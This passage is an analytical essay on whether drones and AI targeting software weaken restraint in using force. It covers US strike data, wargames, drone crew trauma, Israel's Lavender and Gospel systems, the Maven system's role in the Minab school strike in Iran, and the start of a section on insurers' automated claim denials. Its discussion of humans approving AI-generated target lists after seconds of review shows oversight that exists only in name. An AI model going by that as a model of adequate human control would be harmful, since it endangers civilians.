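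They also warned, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, that accurate weapons may make policymakers "lax in their moral decision-making" about targets. A missile can hit one particular car, but terms like "terrorist" and "contingent threat" don't settle who may be targeted. The political philosopher Michael Walzer (2016) similarly argues in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* that the ease of using drones tempts leaders to strike more often and to relax their own rules. He thinks American presidents had already relaxed theirs without public debate.

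This argument is about leaders, not drone crews. A president who sends troops may have to answer for their deaths, and using a drone instead mostly spares the president from this. The crew no longer risk being shot down, but they still have to kill someone and may have to live with it.

### Public support for a war without casualties

If fear of a public backlash restrains leaders, drones should weaken that restraint by making the public object less. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested this with more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each read one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings, or protect a government from violent overthrow. The drone stories said that no American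 personnel would be at risk.

Participants preferred drones to ground troops for all four aims, and to piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. On a four-point scale, the average answer for drones was just below "somewhat approve", and the averages for the other methods were lower but still above "somewhat disapprove". Support differed about as much between drones and ground troops as it did between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

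People also seem to care whether an attack will work. Walsh and Schulzke discuss a 2014 poll on striking the armed group Islamic State, in which more people wanted to use piloted aircraft alongside drones and missiles than wanted to use drones and missiles alone.

The experiment probably understates the effect on leaders, because it described a war that the government had announced. Many drone strikes were covert. A president who can keep a strike out of the news doesn't need the public's approval, and secrecy is easier when no soldier can die or be captured.

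### How often the United States has struck

The strike counts at first seem to fit the moral hazard argument well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017) counts 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama. Obama ordered more in his first year than Bush did in eight years. The table shows the think tank New America's figures for strikes under Obama, as compiled in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016). Drones carried out about 95 per cent of these strikes.

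| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | Total | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 57 | 98–108 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 | 18–25 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 | 88 | 53–67 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 | 106 | 20–21 |
| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 53 | 20–26 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 | 42 | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 39 | 2 |
| 2016, to 9 June | 3 | 16 | 9 | 28 | 0–3 |

Other trackers get different numbers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 128 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, and its estimates of civilian deaths are several times the government's. But it recorded the same steep fall in strikes there, to three in 2016. American drones didn't become harder to use in those years. The Bureau says the cause is unclear, and suggests that the United States may have run out of targets after a Pakistani ground offensive drove many militants into Afghanistan.

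Somalia is a better test, because the number of strikes there has gone both up and down under four administrations that all had drones.

| Administration | Change in the rules | Strikes in Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–2016 | Tightened in 2013 | 32–39 | 4–5 |
| Trump, first term | Loosened in 2017 | 202 | About 50 |
| Biden | Tightened in 2021 | 48 | 12 |
| Trump, second term to 3 December 2026 | Loosened in 2025 | 230 | About 120 |

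The first figure comes from the Bureau, the second from DePetris and the third from Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). The last is the sum of the record 124 strikes in 2025, reported in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), and the 106 that US Africa Command had acknowledged by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). Some of these strikes came from piloted aircraft.

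American drones first struck Somalia in 2011, and for the next four years the United States carried out no more than five strikes a year there, by New America's count. So having an easier way to kill wasn't enough to produce a bombing campaign. The big increases came after presidents changed the rules. According to Informed Comment (2018), the Trump administration reportedly exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from limits on targeting in March 2017. Airwars reports 126 strikes in Yemen and 35 in Somalia for Trump's first year, compared with the Bureau's counts of 38 and 14 for 2016. In Pakistan, by contrast, the pace stayed low. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) counts 13 strikes in 2015 and 2016 and 12 from 2017 to mid-2018.

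The rules affected the grounds for a strike as well as the number of strikes. DePetris reports that Trump's first administration lowered the standard of evidence for killing suspected militants. Both Bush and Obama had already allowed "signature strikes", in which the United States kills unidentified people because they behave like militants. In the earlier fraud example, the equivalent would be changing the threshold itself.

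One of Biden's rules required White House approval for strikes in countries with few American troops, so a senior official had to spend time on each strike and answer for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended that requirement in 2025, according to the Trinidad Tribune's *US dramatically escalates air strikes on Somalia under Trump this year*. Strikes then rose sharply, as critics of making strikes easier would predict. But the analyst David Sterman also saw "a demand signal from the White House for escalation", and a president who wants more strikes can get them by asking. We can't separate the two causes using the number of strikes, because the same administration ended the requirement and wanted more strikes.

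### Did the 2013 guidance hold strikes back?

In May 2013, Obama issued guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. The drones stayed the same, so any change that followed should reflect the rule or something else that happened at the time.

Strikes fell from 106 in 2012 to 42 in 2014, but the guidance probably did little to cause most of that fall. Strikes in Pakistan had already dropped from 100 to 48 in the two years before the guidance. In Yemen they fell from 56 in 2012 to 17 in 2014, then rose to 24 in 2015. In Somalia they rose slowly throughout.

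Civilian deaths per strike are better evidence that the rule worked. New America recorded roughly one civilian death for every three strikes from 2010 to 2012, and one for every 11 to 16 strikes from 2014 to June 2016. A rule about civilians should lower this rate without necessarily reducing the number of strikes, since crews can wait until the target is alone.

Even here, part of the improvement came before the guidance existed. In Pakistan, civilian deaths fell from at least 49 in 72 strikes in 2011 to about 4 in 48 strikes in 2012. The decline in Yemen fits the timing of the guidance better. At least 17 civilians died there in 25 strikes in 2013, five in 17 strikes in 2014, and none in the 40 strikes from then until June 2016. The Bureau, which usually finds more civilian deaths than others do, also recorded none in Yemen in 2016. These counts depend on reports from remote and dangerous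 places, but it would be odd for reporters to start missing deaths just as the rule changed.

Walzer could reply that if drones tempt presidents to loosen the rules, they partly cause the surge in strikes that follows. That may be true of 2017 and 2025. But Obama and Biden tightened the rules with the same weapons available, so presidents can resist the temptation. However, the next president can undo their restraint with a directive, without complaint from soldiers' families.

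### Added strikes or replaced ones?

A rise in drone strikes doesn't show that restraint has weakened if the drones replaced other uses of force. The Bureau notes that drones suited Obama's wish to keep fighting al-Qaeda while getting out of costly ground wars. A drone strike that replaces a commando raid or a bombing run may kill fewer people.

In Yemen and Somalia, this probably happened to some extent. Obama's first strike in Yemen, in 2009, used cluster munitions and did not involve a drone. The commanders thought they were attacking al-Qaeda but hit a tribe, killing 55 people, including 21 children. In Somalia, American special forces and gunships had been fighting militants since 2007, four years before the first drone strike there.

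In Pakistan, by contrast, every American airstrike in New America's data between 2009 and mid-2016 was carried out by a drone. Pakistan was officially an American partner, and sending piloted bombers over it hundreds of times would have been a much more serious step. Without drones, the United States would probably have left many of the people it targeted alone, or left them to the Pakistani army.

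Drones may also have replaced arrests. Walsh and Schulzke quote the scholar David Dunn, who argues that drones made it politically and technically easier to kill terrorist suspects than to arrest them. Replacing arrests with killings would be a loss of restraint even if it spared soldiers dangerous raids, because someone arrested by mistake can be released.

Some writers think critics of drone strikes ignore the harm that can follow from not striking. An article in War on the Rocks argues that leaders who avoid the political risk of a strike should answer for the civilians whom terrorists then kill, and calls this a moral hazard too. Like the missed fraud in the earlier example, these deaths follow from a failure to act, and they are a fair objection to anyone who counts only wrongful strikes. But the objection supports striking only when the evidence is good, and doesn't justify accepting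 weaker evidence because the weapon is cheap.

### When the drone is the loss

Drones can also make people less violent, because nobody grieves for a lost machine, so its loss provokes less of the anger that pushes leaders towards force. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died.

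All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

There were only seven teams, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If three teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. A survey of 158 American officers gave a similar result. Those who read about a lost drone chose milder responses than those who read about a lost crewed plane, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone can't explain the difference.

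These wargames began after the plane had gone down, so they don't test whether officers send drones more readily. Lin-Greenberg argued in a 2020 abstract that drones lead states to use force more often, and the published paper cites research in which American presidents and security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Another of his wargames suggested that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expect a mild reaction.

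On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump prepared to retaliate and then called the strikes off. He wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, and it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that, because the aircraft was a drone, its loss did not start a wider war.

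Trump's account supports that conclusion, but it also describes ordinary deliberation, in which he asked how many people would die and changed his mind when he heard the answer. Nobody can know whether the same answer would have stopped him if an American crew had died too, though his remark about the empty drone suggests it might not have.

The case resembles the earlier driving experiment, in which people cooperated more when they decided before they could feel the heat. Distance can reduce a leader's anger over a loss as well as their reluctance to kill. But the reduction in anger helps only in conflicts where both sides can retaliate. In Somalia and Pakistan, the United States was mostly striking militants who couldn't shoot back at its drones, so the wargames provide little reassurance about those campaigns.

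### The crews

US Air Force research suggests that American drone crews do not find killing easy, even though they work far from any danger. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators, about half of those they approached, and 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers cite PTSD rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment and about 3.5 per cent a year among American adults.

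Medical records showed a rate below 1 per cent among drone operators. Those records probably miss some cases, because a diagnosis can cost pilots their permission to fly, which gives them a reason to avoid doctors. *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (Psychiatric News, 2013) reports little difference between 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft, also based on Air Force records. Both groups have a reason to hide symptoms, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

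Some of the strain comes from long hours. Chappelle and colleagues found that operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. What the crews saw also mattered. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covered 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, and 6.15 per cent of them met the criteria. The risk was higher among those who had more often watched enemy forces kill bystanders, or who felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death.

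Researchers have not settled how common PTSD is among drone crews. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a PTSD rate of 8.2 per cent within two years among US Army drone operators, and reports that some studies find as much PTSD among drone crews as among certain combat troops. Congress ordered a new study of the crews' mental health in its defence act for 2026, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

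Drone crews still feel distress at killing from a distance because their cameras show them the target up close. A fighter pilot may drop a bomb on people he never sees and fly home. Drone crews often watch the same piece of ground for days or even months, WRVO (2011) reports, and see a man with his family before receiving an order to shoot him. Campo (2015), an Air Force officer, explains that the sensor operator has to keep the camera on the target while the missile is in the air, and both crew members watch it hit. About 74 per cent of the drone pilots he interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. *The Distance Paradox*, a British study of Reaper drone crews, notes that physical and psychological distance had increased together through the history of weapons until drones separated them.

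The studies are strong evidence that killing through a machine can still distress the killer, but much weaker evidence that this distress saves lives. Someone can follow an order promptly and still have nightmares about it for years, and the studies measured symptoms without counting the shots that crews refused or delayed.

Crews also don't usually choose the target. According to Campo, they position the aircraft and fire after someone else has approved the use of weapons. Fisher wanted the president to feel what death is before ordering it. In the drone program, the pilot and sensor operator feel this instead of the president, although they have the least say in the decision.

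### More time to watch and wait

Defenders of drones argue that they give crews more time to deliberate. A soldier under fire has to decide in seconds whether the figure in a doorway is holding a weapon, but a drone crew can watch for hours, ask for a second opinion and wait for children to leave. Walsh and Schulzke describe an argument by the philosopher Bradley Strawser and others that commanders can set stricter rules for drones because a crew in no danger never has to shoot in self-defence. If so, drones remove the danger to the attacker but also allow more time to look for reasons not to attack.

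The strikes in Yemen after 2013 suggest that watching for longer can work, but it helps only if the crew and their commanders are willing to change their minds. In August 2021, American forces followed the wrong car in Kabul for hours before a drone strike that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. Signature strikes similarly use long surveillance to build a case for killing someone whose name the crew never learns.

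Drone strikes were also not clearly more careful than ordinary bombing. Common Dreams' *Obama's secret wars public record suggests far worse reality* (2016) points out that, by the government's own estimate, covert strikes under Obama killed about one civilian for every seven strikes. United Nations data for Afghanistan in 2014 give one for every 11 international airstrikes. The two campaigns had different targets and terrain, and the covert figure covers seven years, including the worst early ones. Still, if hours of watching reliably protected civilians, one would expect the covert strikes to have the lower rate of civilian deaths.

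### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Most of this evidence is about expensive American drones used against enemies who had none. In Ukraine, both armies now use huge numbers of small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. Pilots steer many of them into their targets using a camera on the front. The governments were already at war, so we can't learn from these drones whether leaders start wars more readily, but we can learn something about the people who operate them.

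In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to kill civilians in and around the city of Kherson. The operators could see their victims on video as they chased them. Seeing victims up close distresses many American drone crews, but it evidently doesn't restrain operators whose commanders order, reward or tolerate the killing of civilians.

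Cheap drones also fit Lin-Greenberg's findings about retaliation. About 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. NATO aircraft shot some of them down and Poland called for consultations with its allies, but nobody attacked Russia. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", because governments will use them in disputes where they wouldn't risk a crew, and will tolerate losing them. Whether or not Moscow meant the drones to enter Poland, sending 20 piloted bombers would have been far riskier, and Poland would have found it much harder to respond with consultations.

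## Machine-made target lists in Gaza and Iran

Armed drones took crews out of danger, but people still had to find the targets. In Gaza and Iran, software has taken over much of that search. It sorts through intelligence, then proposes and ranks people and buildings to bomb. An officer approves or rejects each strike. This saves officers time and effort, and lets them put some of the responsibility on a machine. Armies reveal little about how they choose targets, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials.

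### From data to a strike

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides it into six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and damage assessment. It follows a fictional case through these stages, using kinds of software that it says advanced militaries already have.

The case begins when a program that scans satellite images flags trucks at a disused community centre. The army then tracks every phone that enters the site. When one of the phones sends a text, software intercepts it and translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst on duty has only the machine translation, because they can't read the dialect and have no translator to ask.

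The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. It uses his contacts, posts and movements to score how likely he is to belong to the enemy force. He scores seven on a scale of 1 to 10, which is the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Commanders quickly sign off on the report and send a surveillance drone. The drone's software identifies men of military age loading crates onto trucks, and the analyst concludes that the crates are probably connected to recent attacks.

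People make several decisions in this story, but the commanders' approval adds little to the analyst's, because their report rests on evidence that the analyst only half read. Someone also decided, long before, that a score of seven was enough to make a person a target. Lowering the cut-off to six would add targets without the army learning anything new about them, just as a lower threshold produced more accusations in the fraud example.

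Airwars invented the case, including the three minutes, to make a point. Armies can also spend months or years studying fixed targets such as bases, which matters for what happened in Iran.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used one system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), to propose buildings as targets and another to propose people. The Conversation cites a 2023 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

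Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. By those figures, the rate rose 730-fold, but Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with an 11-day war, and his figures don't show whether the old and new targets had to meet the same standard.

Lavender is an AI system that proposes people as targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets. By their account, Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1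 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.

+972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, including junior ones, and marked their homes for possible air strikes. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family.

Abraham reports that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. It found that about 90 per cent had ties to Hamas, and then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

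The true number depends on what the army counted as a militant. One officer told Abraham that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The officers also described limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Nordot gives these as 15 or 20 for a low-level member of Hamas and as many as 100 for a commander, as when the army flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023. Under the lower limit, an officer could approve a strike that he expected to kill one junior militant and 20 of his relatives and neighbours. Even if Lavender had identified militants perfectly, it wouldn't have prevented such deaths, because the army had accepted them in advance.

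### The 20-second check

The 20-second figure in Hoque's Fast Company article comes from one of these officers. In the passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, the officer says he spent about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But this check can't catch a man whom Lavender has wrongly marked as a militant, or a phone that has passed from one man to another.

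The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike.

The two sides disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of the checks could both be true, because the military described its directives and the officers may have ignored them. Six anonymous people can't establish how a whole army behaved, and the 20-second figure comes from one man's memory of the early part of the war. But the six had first-hand knowledge, and some of what they said reflects badly on them. The military could answer them with figures on how long its analysts spent on each name and how many names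 they rejected.

Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or 23 eight-hour days for 100 officers. This assumes that each name needs only one review, that the reviewers do nothing else, and that half an hour is enough to read the evidence. Israel had just called up about 300,000 reservists. Few of them could read raw intelligence, but the army could probably have found 100 who could.

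The officer told Abraham that he checked dozens of targets a day. If that means 50, his checks took about 17 minutes a day. Unless he had a lot of other work, he had time to spend several minutes on each target but chose not to or saw no point in it. The army's orders gave him little reason to do more, since they didn't require officers to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence.

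All this fits the second step of the claim, that people deliberate less when a decision is less of a burden, but the evidence would be stronger with a fair comparison from before the war. According to Abraham, analysts used to go through a long process before the army could target a senior commander in his home. The army rarely targeted junior militants individually, so there is no earlier review time for junior militants to compare with the 20 seconds.

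One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. In the dice experiments, people's answers about guilt showed no such clear sign of relief from distress. But the officer was also saying that vengeance affected the machine's choices less than his colleagues'. If grieving analysts would have marked even more people on weaker evidence, then using Lavender prevented some mistakes, much as programming a car in advance made drivers less selfish.

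### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a single program in which personnel plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions a strike needs. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

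Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti says that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. But Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a summary that leaves out a doubt about a building can affect where the building is placed on the target list.

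US Central Command ran the American campaign. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials also say Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Both statements could be true even if commanders approved nearly everything Maven recommended, so they are weak evidence of restraint unless we also know how many recommendations commanders turned down.

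Maven's record was a good reason to check its work. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The system may have improved since then. The figures also measure only how well it recognises objects in images, but the worst known mistake of the war was about what a building was used for.

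### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified by name 157 people who died, including 123 children, none older than 13. A United Nations fact-finding mission gives the same figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the number to 156.

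President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reports. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026).

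An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. But the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Until the findings come out, any explanation of the strike depends mostly on leaks.

Most of those leaks point to old data. The school was next to, or inside, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed the site as a military facility. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. Albergotti found new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and mentions of the school in public sources. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. An official quoted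 by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of the process.

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information and a simple internet search might have revealed the school. That may be true of AI in general, but according to EconoTimes's summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, and some Central Command personnel trusted those recommendations too much.

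If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software helped carry an existing mistake through to the strike. Their account also suggests how the trust could have gone wrong. A recommendation from a system that combines many sources looks like independent confirmation of the database. For this site, Maven seems to have repeated what was already in the database, so a reviewer who saw both might have counted the same evidence twice.

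Haste is a less convincing explanation. The compound was a fixed target that had probably been on an American list for years, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. Albergotti writes that reviewers would have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours beforehand. If it takes two hours to compare old and new satellite images of a site and search for it online, fifty analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. A much larger list would take longer, but the Pentagon had time to start earlier.

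Three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, which senior officials ignored, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Both reports suggest that the military had given up checks it could have made. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

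The choice of weapon removed another chance to notice the school. Unlike a drone's missile, a Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that planners loaded in advance, so nobody needs to be watching when it arrives.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike on the wrong car in Kabul. These cases show that the American military can make such mistakes without Maven. Finding out whether Maven makes them more or less common would require comparing the number of mistakes per thousand targets before and after its introduction. Even if that rate stayed the same, faster targeting would produce more mistakes. At a rate of one wrong site per thousand, the 13,000 targets of the first month would include 13 wrong sites.

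### How long could a reviewer spend on each target?

Whether the targets in the Iran campaign could have been checked properly depends on how many people were checking them, though critics often infer from the campaign's pace that nobody could have done so. The table assumes that reviewers had to approve 1,000 targets, worked around the clock in shifts, did nothing else, and rejected none. The number of reviewers is a guess.

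| Reviewers on duty at any time | One review per target, over 24 hours | One review per target, over 48 hours | Three reviews per target, over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 144 minutes | 24 minutes |

The last column covers the case where an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target. Reviewing rejected targets takes time too, so all these times would halve if reviewers rejected as many targets as they approved. The times would rise if Israeli officers approved some of the 1,000.

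Ten reviewers on duty would have 14 minutes for each target, which is enough to read a summary and look at a recent photograph, but probably not to discover that a military database is years out of date. At the month's average of about 433 targets a day, they would have 33 minutes for each. The 20-second check would hardly ever be necessary, since at that speed one person could approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

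So the number of strikes alone doesn't show that reviewers had only seconds. A proper check would have needed few extra staff for a military that was firing cruise missiles on the same day. Adding 40 reviewers to an initial ten would have allowed more than an hour for each target.

### Does approval amount to control?

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This is apparently the hearing recorded in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives.

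The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance, and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from Central Command or Palantir, which would know much better how long reviews take and how many recommendations commanders reject. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what critics fear than of how often approval fails.

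The Gaza and Minab cases suggest two ways human review can fail. In the Gaza case, the officer who checked only whether a target was male could reject a name, but he looked at almost nothing that could have given him a reason to. In the Minab case, the reviewers may have had plenty of time, but they seem to have relied on outdated information. Slowing the process down would help a reviewer like the Gaza officer only if he used the extra time, and would help reviewers like those in the Minab case only if someone gave them newer information.

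The commission's record also includes an August 2026 New York Times article about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. Nobody approves individual strikes by such a weapon.

In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser asks whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether it should. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose help the attacker needs, or lose the trust of local people who supply intelligence. Summers argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and that they should decide now which judgments to leave to people and use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up strikes.

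His distinction matters because restraint often means deciding against a strike that the law allows. A system that ranks targets by military value gives commanders reasons to strike but few to hold back. Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, told Newsweek that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor's article appeared almost nine months into the war, when Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

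### Software or orders?

In Gaza, according to Abraham, the army decided after 7 October to treat every member of the groups' military wings as a target, regardless of rank. It then turned to the Lavender software because analysts couldn't vet tens of thousands of people by hand. People also set the limits on civilian deaths, chose how broadly to define a militant, and told officers they didn't have to examine the evidence.

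The 2021 war supports the view that such software doesn't lead to mass killing by itself. Israel already had the Gospel then, and about 250 people died in Gaza in 11 days. Gaza's health ministry counted more than ten times as many deaths in the first 11 days of the war that began in October 2023. The comparison is rough, because Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israeli leaders wanted a far larger war. Lavender's wide use was also new, but the motive and the looser rules came from people.

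Still, the army would have struggled to carry out its order without software. Progressive Hub quotes a 2021 book in which the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, writing as "Brigadier General Y.S.", hoped that such technology would resolve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Critics of automation, however, see approval as the point where an officer might notice that the evidence is poor, and an army that treats approval as a bottleneck is likely to keep it short.

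The deaths may not divide into a share due to the software and a share due to orders, because the two multiply each other's effects. An imaginary army that makes 100 strikes and allows two civilian deaths in each allows a maximum of 200 deaths. Software that raises the number of strikes to 1,000 raises the maximum to 2,000. An order that allows 20 deaths per strike does the same. Together they raise it to 20,000. Of the 19,800 additional deaths allowed, the software alone would account for 1,800, the order alone would account for another 1,800, and the other 16,200 require both.

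In Iran, the known failures at Minab were mostly decisions by managers and commanders, such as cutting the civilian-harm staff and ignoring warnings about old intelligence. Without Maven, the United States would probably have struck fewer sites on the first day. It might still have struck the one at Minab, because a Revolutionary Guard compound would have been an obvious target on any list. Software may have made the civilian-harm staff easier to do without, since it kept producing target lists after they were gone, but no published evidence shows that the Pentagon cut them for this reason.

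Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, The Yeshiva World reports. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. It still can't correct the military's main databases by itself. These changes could make reviewers deliberate more, because a warning about a new wall or a school listing gives them a reason to stop. But people warned the Pentagon before Minab and it didn't act, so Maven's warnings will help only if somebody has the time and authority to take a target off the list.

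## Health insurers that deny claims in bulk

Armies rarely reveal how long an officer spends on each target, but internal records from several American health insurers have become public. Journalists obtained spreadsheets from Cigna, one of the largest, and a Senate subcommittee collected more than 280,000 pages from three of its competitors. The records include review times and denial rates and, for one medical test, show how Cigna handled claims before it used software to process them.

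### What a doctor's signature used to cost

An American insurer can refuse to pay before treatment, if it requires the patient's doctor to get approval first (prior authorisation), or afterwards, when it reviews the bill. Office staff can issue administrative refusals, for example when a plan doesn't cover a service at all. Other refusals are judgments about medical necessity, in which the plan covers the service but the insurer thinks this patient doesn't need it.

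Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise. Typically, a nurse would screen the claim before passing it to the medical director. Former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars.

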